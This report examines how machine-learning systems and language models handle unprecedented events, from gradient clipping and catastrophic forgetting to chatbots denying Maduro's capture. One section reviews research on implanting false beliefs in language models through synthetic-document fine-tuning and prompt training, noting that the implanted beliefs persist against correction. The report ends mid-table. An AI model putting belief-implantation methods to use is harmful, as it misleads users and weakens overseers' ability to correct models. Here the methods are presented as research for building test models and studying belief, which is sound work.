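Classifiers and language models usually have a different loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The gradient for that outcome's score, which determines how hard the example pushes the score up, is p − 1. If the model gave the outcome one chance in a million, the gradient is −0.999999, only twice as large as the −0.5 for an outcome with even odds, although the loss is about 20 times as large. The score of the one-in-a-million outcome has to rise by about 13.8 relative to the alternatives before the model gives it even odds.

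### Gradient clipping limits the jolt

Very large gradients can wreck a network in a single step, so engineers usually cap them. If g is the gradient, ‖g‖ its overall size and k the cap, clipping replaces g with

g × k/‖g‖ whenever ‖g‖ > k.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proposed this clipping rule, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it almost standard in training large language models. The rule keeps the direction of the step the same. With a cap of 0.5, the extreme outcome in the example moves the prediction by 0.05 instead of 0.2. An outcome of 1,000 or a million would move it by the same amount, much as the Huber loss limits the influence of a distant reading. Clipping also shrinks the contributions of the 99 ordinary examples in the same batch.

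Adam, an optimizer common in language model training, similarly limits how far one large gradient can move a weight, even without clipping. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At common settings, a new gradient g makes up 10% of the first average and g² makes up 5% of the second. If g is far larger than any recent gradient, the weight moves by about 0.1g/√(0.05g²) times the learning rate, which is 0.45 times the learning rate however large g is.

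Capping a batch's average gradient can miss extreme examples because averaging has already diluted them. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) reports that when training the image classifier AlexNet, a cap of 15 on the batch gradient took effect only about once per pass through the training data, although a few images appeared to have very large gradients. Capping each image's gradient before averaging reduced those images' influence and made training more stable.

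That helps if the unusual examples are mislabeled images, but it would treat the first record of a real crisis the same way. *Toward Efficient Gradient-Based Value Estimation* (2023) addresses cases where rare, very large gradients carry important information. It proposes splitting such an example's update into smaller ones spread over later steps. In the one-weight model, ten updates of 0.02 would replace a single update of 0.2, which avoids a sudden large change without discarding most of the signal.

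### Extra weight for rare examples can fade

Engineers can also multiply a rare example's loss by a constant. In the one-weight model, multiplying the loss on the extreme outcome by 10,000 raises the final prediction from 0.0001 to about 1. The multiplier has this effect because the model can't fit all the outcomes and has to compromise. A large network can often fit every training example, and then there is no compromise for the multiplier to change.

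Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected the share of images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation. On a typical test image, 82% of the networks with different class weights agreed on the label, close to the 78% for networks that differed only in their random initialization. The effect of weighting also faded in BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases.

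A classifier with two training examples shows why. Suppose an ordinary example lies at x = −1 and a rare one at x = 1, and the score is s(x − b), where b is the boundary between the classes and s is the steepness. Once the scores are large, the total loss is approximately

e^(−s(1 + b)) + w × e^(−s(1 − b)),

where w is the weight on the rare example. The best boundary is b = −ln(w)/(2s). With w = 256, the boundary moves 0.55 toward the ordinary example when s is 5, but only 0.055 when s is 50. Both examples are already on the correct side, so training can keep lowering the loss by raising s, and the boundary drifts back to the middle. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, develop a formal theory of this effect.

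L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, keeps s from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They considered the penalty an unsatisfactory remedy because a rare example's influence then depends on the penalty's strength, which engineers choose for other reasons.

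These results matter most when engineers train a model with many passes over a small set of crisis data. Language models often train on most of their pretraining data only once, so they are less likely to fit every example.

### Learning the new data can damage old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. It can occur even if one model could fit both the old and new data. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand as a + bz, where z is 1 in a crisis and 0 otherwise. Training on ordinary days gave a = 10 and left b at 0. Demand in the crisis is 4. If engineers continue training on crisis days alone, a and b always receive the same gradient, so they share the correction equally and end at a = 7 and b = −3. The model now predicts crisis demand correctly, but its prediction for ordinary days has fallen from 10 to 7 without any new evidence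 about them.

If engineers mix ordinary days into the new data, a method called replay, training leads to a = 10 and b = −6, and both predictions are right. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in language models. It adds that a small model pretrained on a very large dataset may have no spare capacity and so be unable to learn anything new without overwriting something.

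According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), earlier work commonly found that the text a pretrained model predicts worst causes most of the forgetting. Giving such text less weight can protect old skills, but the model then learns the new names and facts in it poorly. The paper instead proposes smaller learning rates for batches with a high loss and larger ones as the model gets closer to the new data, so the model adapts most slowly when the data is most surprising.

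How much a network forgets during retraining also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for answers it generates itself. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. Models forgot more when their answers to the new task moved further from the original model's, and reinforcement learning favored solutions close to the original. Reinforcement learning is less useful after a black swan, because a model that gives the right answer only one time in a million has almost no chance to be rewarded for it.

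Forgetting is also easy to miss. *CapTrack* (2026) found that most earlier studies tested only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use, so a retrained model can pass its tests and still have lost skills that nobody checked.

### Networks can lose the ability to learn

A network that keeps training for a long time can also become worse at learning new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this by turning the photo collection ImageNet into a series of 2,000 tasks. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 images of two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, then classified 200 new images. Accuracy fell even though the tasks did not get harder. In an earlier version of the study, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, accuracy dropped from 89% on an early task to 77% on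 the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model.

Another experiment resembles the choice engineers face after a shock between updating an old network and training a new one. A network learned to recognize five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, with all the earlier images still in its training data. At every stage, the researchers also trained a new network from scratch. The original network did better at first, but fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate by the end. In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot had to relearn how to walk each time the friction of the floor changed. A standard reinforcement learning method did well until the first change and then got progressively worse. It eventually failed even when the friction stayed constant.

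Many units in the failing networks had become inactive or nearly identical to others, and the weights in the robot's network had grown. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer and occasionally resets the least useful ones. A reset unit receives new random incoming weights, while its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb existing predictions. It can't be reset again for a while. In the last layer of the network that learned 100 classes, the method reset about one of 512 units every 200 steps. It prevented the decline in both image experiments and, when combined with a small penalty on large weights, largely prevented it in the robot experiment.

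Dohare and colleagues say that loss of plasticity may not occur when a network learns only a few tasks. Retraining a network once after a shock is therefore much less risky than updating it daily for years, unless its original training was already very long.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining and trained each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model beforehand. Changing the weights by the same amount did more damage in models that had been pretrained for longer. This explanation is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn. Models with 7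 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. At first, the earlier training helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but all of them eventually began to learn it more slowly. The decline started almost immediately in the smallest models and after seven rotations in one with 83 million parameters. Three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so the decline does not require abrupt changes in the data.

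They estimated the onset as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by about 77%. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters, which roughly agrees with Springer and colleagues, and after 9 trillion for 7 billion. Developers have already trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. However, 7 billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of the largest model behind the formula, and most of the measured changes were small.

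Stronger weight decay during pretraining may help a model adapt later. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and the usual setting is 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different settings and then fine-tuned them on new tasks. Settings of 0.3 to 1.0 gave the best results. In one case, the stronger setting made the model worse after pretraining but better after fine-tuning, so engineers who select a model by its pretraining score may choose one that adapts less well. *FIRE* (2026) found that resetting all of a language model's weights before continued pretraining gave worse results than keeping a model that had already lost some of its ability to learn.

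### Outcomes arrive late and can mislead

Engineers also have to wait for outcomes before they can retrain a model. If it predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks, they may wait up to two weeks to learn whether it was right. In an epidemic that doubles every four days, the number of cases grows to about 11 times its original size in that time. The first outcomes to arrive may be unrepresentative, because short hospital stays end before long ones. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used hospital data in which the label for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, came from codes assigned at discharge, which don't record when the condition began.

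The meaning of a label can also change. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) followed sepsis at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Mortality fell from 33.4% to 14.9% among patients with sepsis associated with COVID-19, but stayed near 14.5% among those with presumed bacterial sepsis. A model retrained on patients from the first months would have learned a real difference in mortality between the two groups that later almost disappeared. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* similarly warns that a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination would greatly overestimate the risk of death afterward.

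A model's own decisions can also distort its next training set. Suppose a warning sign carries a 30% risk of sepsis, and a model issues an alert whenever the risk is above 20%. Doctors treat these patients early, and only 10% develop sepsis. A model retrained on the new records estimates the sign's risk at 10% and stops issuing alerts, so the risk returns to 30%. To avoid this, engineers have to record which patients were treated because of an alert and account for that treatment in retraining.

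### Hospital models during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic tested many deployed models at once, including the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model issued alerts for 9% of patients each day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

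Hospitals had canceled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards, but this can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the patients who left had an alert, the 953 alerts would have amounted to 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts, which may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were severely ill. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the study shows that the burden on staff grew, but not whether the model's predictions got worse.

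Five weeks after the first cases, the model had not recovered and was still issuing alerts for 23% of patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan had reported too many alerts, and the university had paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after it hospitalized its first COVID-19 patient.

Other hospital models did better. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and found neither a surge in alerts nor a significant loss of accuracy during the pandemic. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For kidney injury at one hospital, this was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. The measure depends only on the order of patients, so it would stay the same if every predicted risk doubled. The predicted risks for sepsis and delirium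 did become less consistent with actual rates. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, which sells hospital software.

A more recent study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), directly tested retraining a neural network. It used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate a network that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts without waiting for patients' outcomes, the researchers compared a trained network's outputs for patients from the latest 14 days with its outputs for earlier patients. They found no detectable shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but they did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. Updating the network whenever this method detected a shift significantly improved its predictions during the pandemic.

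A detector of this kind can raise an alarm before any outcomes are known, but retraining still requires them. It can also miss a change in death rates among patients whom the network can't distinguish from earlier ones. Shifts other than the pandemic were also harmful. After one hospital changed how often it ordered a common heart test, the model's ranking accuracy fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases and by 0.23 for those with mental and neurodevelopmental disorders.

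### Electricity demand in the French lockdown

Electricity companies had a great advantage over hospitals because they learned the true demand almost immediately. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested several ways of updating a forecasting model of the type used by EDF, the French supplier where all three researchers worked. The model adds together separate curves for inputs such as temperature and time of year, so it is simpler than a neural network. The table shows the average error as a percentage of demand.

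| Method | September 2019 to March 15, 2020 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no drift allowed | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, gradual drift allowed | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Same filter, with a break set at March 16 | Not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on recent data | Not applicable | 2.78% | 1.80% |
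| Weighted combination of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter without drift gave the lockdown days no more weight than days from years earlier, so it hardly improved on the original model. Setting a break made the filter rely less on its old estimates, and it then adapted much faster. The engineers supplied the date of the break, which was easy for a national lockdown but would be harder for an unannounced change.

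The best combination still had twice its usual error in the first month, but afterward it was within about 0.2 percentage points of its earlier accuracy. The original model also improved in this second period, when consumption was changing less abruptly.

Two sources of outside knowledge helped at the start. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues adjusted the French model using the changes they had measured there. On the first two days, this reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and by the second period the adjusted model's error was 6.09%, almost twice that of the original. The other source was the observation that every day of the lockdown resembled a Saturday. A model that treated every day as a Saturday predicted too little demand and was poor by itself, with an error of 6.09% in the first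 month. But the other models predicted too much, and adding the Saturday model to the combination lowered the error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

### An online grocer's security system

Commercial cases are less well documented. Kahn (2020), in *This is not a drill*, reports that traffic to the website of Ocado, a British online grocer, reached four times its previous peak in March 2020. The company's security software, which used machine learning to detect unusual behavior, classified the surge as a cyberattack and was about to block the customers when managers intervened. The immediate remedy was this human override instead of retraining. The account comes from a company spokesman and gives no error rates or recovery time.

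If the software had blocked those customers, it would have had fewer examples of legitimate heavy traffic to learn from. Keeping the crisis data also has risks. Jay Schuren, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, told Kahn that a sales model trained on weeks of panic buying might treat that level of demand as normal. Customers with months of toilet paper at home would stop buying it, and the model would miss a fall in demand that a human analyst would expect.

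## How language models respond to evidence they find implausible

Early on January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. President Trump announced the operation on social media hours after the attack (Fortune, 2026). When WIRED asked chatbots about it that day, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot had not made this mistake.

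A language model can get information about an event like this from its training or its prompt. Training can store that information in the model's weights, but only if the event happened before the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data end. The prompt can describe the event in the user's own words or in search results that the chatbot's software adds to the question.

Text in a prompt can contradict what a model learned in training because the world has changed since then, or because the text is false. The model should follow the text in the first case and reject it in the second, but often only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

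### Why two chatbots denied a real event

WIRED blamed ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from a journalism research center at Columbia University, disputes this. The center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5 and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the article attributes the earlier error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Chatbots don't search for every question because searches take time and computing power. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

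The second test is weaker evidence because ChatGPT's behavior on January 5 may not show how it usually decides whether to search. Marcus found the problem gone within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. Still, the answer changed, probably without any change to the model's training data, and Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right even though their models also have knowledge cutoffs. So although ChatGPT needed to search because of its cutoff, the cutoff doesn't explain why it failed to do so.

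Search also appeared to be the main weakness in a larger test. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit in which six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news in February 2026. The best one got 95.6% right. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 39% came from failing to find relevant material and 33% from using a related source with different facts. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always extracted the right answer. However, the questions were about details such as figures and locations, and few of the answers would have seemed impossible.

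Not having searched doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the event instead of saying it had no information. A model trained on data up to September 2024 would have no record of a capture in January 2026 whether or not it happened, so under Bayes' rule the missing record doesn't change the odds that it did. The model had reason to think the event unlikely, but not to rule it out.

Models may also be wrong about which events they should know. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, because different stages of training add different knowledge. The cutoffs that companies report and models output can be wrong by months or years.

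Distrust of unlikely claims probably contributed to the denials. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency in *Believe It or Not*, where they tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on surprising events after its cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. They paired each event with a false version in which it hadn't happened. The original model's answers often agreed with the false version because the real events had seemed less plausible. On open-ended questions, it declined to answer about half the time because the event came after its cutoff, which is a better response than a denial.

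If ChatGPT didn't search, its only evidence of the capture was the user's question. The Maduro test therefore shows a failure to look for evidence more than a failure to learn from it. To measure failures to learn from evidence, researchers have to put the evidence in the prompt.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in documents with incorrect ones, and language models mostly kept to the answers they had learned in training. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), later work traced this result to the crude substitutions and found that leading models readily accepted contradicting evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

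In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how the size of a contradiction affects whether a model accepts the evidence. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and sports records, each with a document containing the answer, and then changed those answers by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, the model adopted the document's answer 61% of the time. The six models tested are now old, but the design is still useful.

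On average, the models adopted a false answer less often the further it was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference source gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg but kept its own answer when they gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". The models were more likely to follow the document when they had given their own answers a low probability.

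A statistical model with heavy-tailed noise discounts extreme readings similarly. Discounting them gives some protection from absurd errors, but a true report of an unprecedented event also contradicts what a model has learned. The altered values in ClashEval were all false, so rejecting an extreme one was always correct, and the test can't measure how often a model would reject a true answer because it seemed too extreme.

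More recent models still accept plausible falsehoods. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions about psychology, economics and health. Every model could answer each question correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, the researchers picked the most plausible wrong answer and had a language model write a document supporting it.

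The models gave the false answer in most of their responses to the multiple-choice questions. GPT and Claude kept to what they had learned more often than the other models, while Gemini's results were closer to those of the two open models. On FaithEval, an older test whose documents contradict common sense more openly, the models mostly resisted the false claims.

About a third of the responses flagged the conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged them least. Gemini and the open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Chat programs often hide that reasoning. Responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to be correct, although some, mainly from Gemini and Qwen, flagged it and still gave the false answer.

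A model that adopts the document's answer isn't necessarily gullible, because someone who supplies a document along with a question may want to know what the document says. A model can't always tell, so it's important to flag the conflict so that the reader can check. When Luo and colleagues embedded the false documents in more realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet, Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models did. GPT-5.4 complied more often, but when it complied, it corrected the false claim more often than the other models did.

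### Beliefs instilled by training

The tests so far put a claim in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Slocum and colleagues also changed the weights by training Llama on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that all treated a false claim as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For comparison, they wrote 20 prompts designed to convince the original model of the same claim and used the most effective one.

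Here, a model believes a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Putting a claim in a model's prompt and training the model to believe it both affected more than direct answers. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F also used the false temperature when it wrote code for an oven. When another model argued against the claim, models that had it only in their prompt often abandoned it, while the trained models usually defended it.

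How well training worked depended on the claim's plausibility. In one test, the researchers trained a smaller Llama model on 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the probe detect the implanted claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
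| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Two out of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probe could not distinguish the most plausible claims from real knowledge. Its ability to detect other false claims doesn't prove that the models disbelieved them, because it may have picked up some quirk of the training documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. But the models' behavior also showed that the least plausible claims were fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

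These results suggest that training on news reports can teach a model about an event like Maduro's capture. The event was surprising, but it didn't contradict any law of nature, and a model with an earlier cutoff would have no record of that day for it to contradict. Teaching a model something that overturned basic physics would be much harder. The method also needs a lot of text, and an obscure event may not produce the thousands of articles that a famous one does.

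Beliefs made durable by training are also hard to correct. Slocum and colleagues asked a trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to think critically about its answers for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. This had almost no effect on the false beliefs, and the model rarely reversed a position it had adopted early in its reasoning. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350 °F was the usual advice for baking cakes and still chose 450 °F. If the first reports of a shock are wrong and a model trains on them, a correction in the prompt may not be enough.

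### Beliefs instilled by prompts

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make claims in the prompt influence models as much as claims learned in training. They trained models on documents about false claims, putting the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then placed new false claims there and measured how often a model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. Qwen3-8B did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000.

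The most implausible claims were among the hardest to instill, as in the earlier study. Claims about events after the training cutoff were also hard to instill, even though nothing in the model's training contradicted them. Because the training data didn't cover these events, the model tended to attribute them to the prompt, which the researchers counted as a failure. When a user told the trained models twice that reliable sources disagreed, they gave up their claims more easily than models trained on a single claim.

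The aim was to build test models with false beliefs, so it made sense to count attribution as a failure. But when a chatbot reads about an unprecedented event, "according to the article you provided" is a good answer, and Luo and colleagues count such attribution as a strength. The original model's 9% score therefore doesn't mean that it ignored 91% of the claims. In a separate test with 80 claims, the original model acted on 30% of them, but on only 8% without citing the prompt.

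Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of doubt inside the network by measuring how strongly its activity pointed toward words such as "false" and "wrong". These signs were strong in the original model when its prompt contained a false claim, but the trained model treated the same claim much like a true one. The training had apparently removed some of the model's resistance to false claims as well as its habit of citing the prompt. Such a model would presumably accept an unlikely but true report in that part of the prompt more readily, but it would also believe whatever else appears there.

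### How far models revise as evidence accumulates

A model that accepts a single report may still revise by the wrong amount as results come in. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose experiments in protein design, chemical reactions and similar problems. In each round, a model received the earlier results and proposed a new batch of experiments. Another language model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to be part of the best solution.

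The researchers judged these estimates by comparing how much the estimates moved with how much uncertainty fell. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, one can measure movement by the squared change in p and uncertainty by p(1 − p). For a Bayesian learner, total movement equals, on average, the total fall in uncertainty. A learner that goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50% has moved 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 but is as uncertain as before. One such swing may be due to chance, but if movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average, the learner is overreacting.

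All the models overreacted, whether or not the prompt gave them the chemical names and properties. Their estimates moved most after the first results, which largely replaced their priors. Later changes were closer to the right size. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models weren't entrenched in their priors. Earlier research found entrenchment when models reasoned repeatedly about forecasts or academic papers, but those models received no new data as they reasoned.

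A model that overreacts to the results it has can still miss an unexpected one because it keeps testing familiar options. In one chemical problem, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, a molecule that binds to the catalyst, over 750 selections. More generally, the models planned to explore but mostly chose experiments similar to those already in the prompt. Removing the record of earlier experiments restored exploration.

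Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found the opposite problem in long games. In one game, Llama 3.1 70B had to use its opponent's moves to work out which of two types the opponent was. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other plays it 40% of the time, each A should double the odds in favor of the first type. The researchers used probes to read the model's estimates from its internal activity and compared each change in the log odds with the correct change.

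The model's updates were about the right size in the early rounds but became too small later. On a log-odds scale, an update half the correct size multiplies the odds by only 1.4 when it should double them. Updates also shrank in other games and in other open models. By the tenth round of the simple games, their correlation with the correct updates had fallen to less than half its starting value.

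The two studies used different models and different measures of belief, so they don't directly contradict each other. In both, early evidence had more influence than later evidence. If that holds for longer conversations, a shock that arrives after many ordinary messages may change a model's expectations less than the same shock would at the start. Neither study tested this, because all the evidence came from a process that stayed the same.

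The Black Swan benchmark, created by Chinchure and colleagues in 2024, uses 1,655 videos of unexpected events to test whether models revise their explanations. A model explains an event from partial footage, then judges whether the explanation still holds after seeing more. The best models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, trailed people by up to 32%. This gap is weak evidence about how current models revise, because the models tested are now old and a low score can come from misreading the video as well as from failing to revise the first explanation.

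### Accepting more truths usually means accepting more falsehoods

Suppose a model gives each surprising report a plausibility score and accepts the report if its score is above a cutoff. Let the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centered on 1 for true reports and 0 for false ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model accepts 69% of true reports and 31% of false ones. Lowering the cutoff to −0.5 raises these shares to 93% and 69%. Raising it to 1.5 reduces them to 31% and 7%.

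Changing the cutoff trades one kind of error for the other, but better judgment can reduce both. If the centers were 2 apart instead of 1, a cutoff halfway between them would accept 84% of the true reports and only 16% of the false ones. The results from ClashEval show that models differed in judgment as well as in caution:

| Model | Adopted a correct document when its own answer was wrong | Adopted a false document when its own answer was right |
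|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

Claude Opus accepted as many corrections as GPT-4o but only about half as many falsehoods, so its advantage didn't come from a general resistance to changing its answers. However, these rates cover everyday disagreements, and a model that handles those well might still reject a true but astonishing report.

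The right amount of caution also depends on what share of surprising documents is correct. If half the documents that conflict with a model's answer are correct, the rates in the table imply that about 74% of the ones Claude Opus accepts are correct, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. If only one in ten is correct, the figures fall to 24% and 14%. A model can safely accept conflicting documents much more often when it reads carefully edited reference works than when it reads anonymous posts after a disaster.

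Fake evidence can also circulate about a shocking event that really happened. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that many images of the captured president were forgeries, although the White House had confirmed the operation. A chatbot had to judge the images separately from the event to avoid accepting the fake photographs as real or treating them as proof that the capture was a hoax.

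The Stanford HAI audit shows how easily language models miss false details in questions. The researchers changed one detail in some of the news questions, such as who had made a statement. The four leading models they tested answered between 88% and 96% of normal questions correctly, but their accuracy on the altered ones ranged from 70% for Grok 4 to 19% for GPT-5.

Flagging a false premise didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right answer only 55% of the time, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and was right 70% of the time. Grok's searches often found the correct facts even when it hadn't flagged the error. Good search can therefore improve accuracy even if the model doesn't question users' premises more often.

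Every altered question contained a false premise, so a model that challenged every premise would have had a perfect detection score. But it would have failed the Maduro test, where the premise was true. A fair test of caution needs both true and false surprising premises.

### Justified doubt and failure to update

A denial can be wrong yet justified by the evidence available at the time, so doubt has to be judged against that evidence. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, does this by giving models only the evidence available at a particular time. About a third of the 4,222 claims in its December 2025 edition are ambiguous on the full evidence, but 3,533 (84%) are ambiguous on the evidence from before the events unfolded, and a model is right to say so. If a model still calls a false claim ambiguous after the evidence has refuted it, *LiveFact* classes the error as over-caution.

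An event's rarity is a poor reason to reject a report of it. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a system that labeled a genuine video of a construction accident as fake because a worker being impaled on a steel bar was "highly improbable". If a given worker has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, there will still be about 100 a year among 100 million workers. The system should have compared how often such videos are genuine with how often people fake them.

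The system then searched for reports of the accident, found none and took this as confirmation. The same reasoning had worked on another video, which claimed that an asteroid had struck the moon. An impact as dramatic as the video claimed would have made news worldwide, so the lack of reports was strong evidence against it. But a local accident might appear only in local media, under terms that an English-language search would miss.

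Suppose each video has a 20% chance of being genuine before the search, and that a search for a fabricated event always finds nothing. If a search for a real asteroid impact would find nothing 1 time in 1,000, then finding nothing lowers the probability that the moon video is genuine to about 1 in 4,000. If a search for a real local accident would find nothing 70% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the probability that the accident video is genuine only to about 15%.

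By this standard, ChatGPT had some reason to doubt the Maduro question before it searched. A user's question is weak evidence that an event happened, because people do ask about things that never happened. But the capture of a president would certainly be in the news, so a search would have been unusually informative whether or not it found reports. Without searching, the model could justify saying that it didn't know whether the capture had happened, but not that it hadn't.

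A model should also doubt a claim less as independent sources confirm it. Rejecting a single anonymous post about a coup is cautious, but a model that goes on to reject matching reports from several news agencies because coups are unlikely has failed to update. Ten websites repeating one agency's report add much less evidence than ten separate investigations would.

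## Methods that help models revise after unprecedented events

Some methods of preparing a model for shocks change the forecast, some change only its stated uncertainty, and others change the training data or who makes the decision.

| Method | What it uses | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
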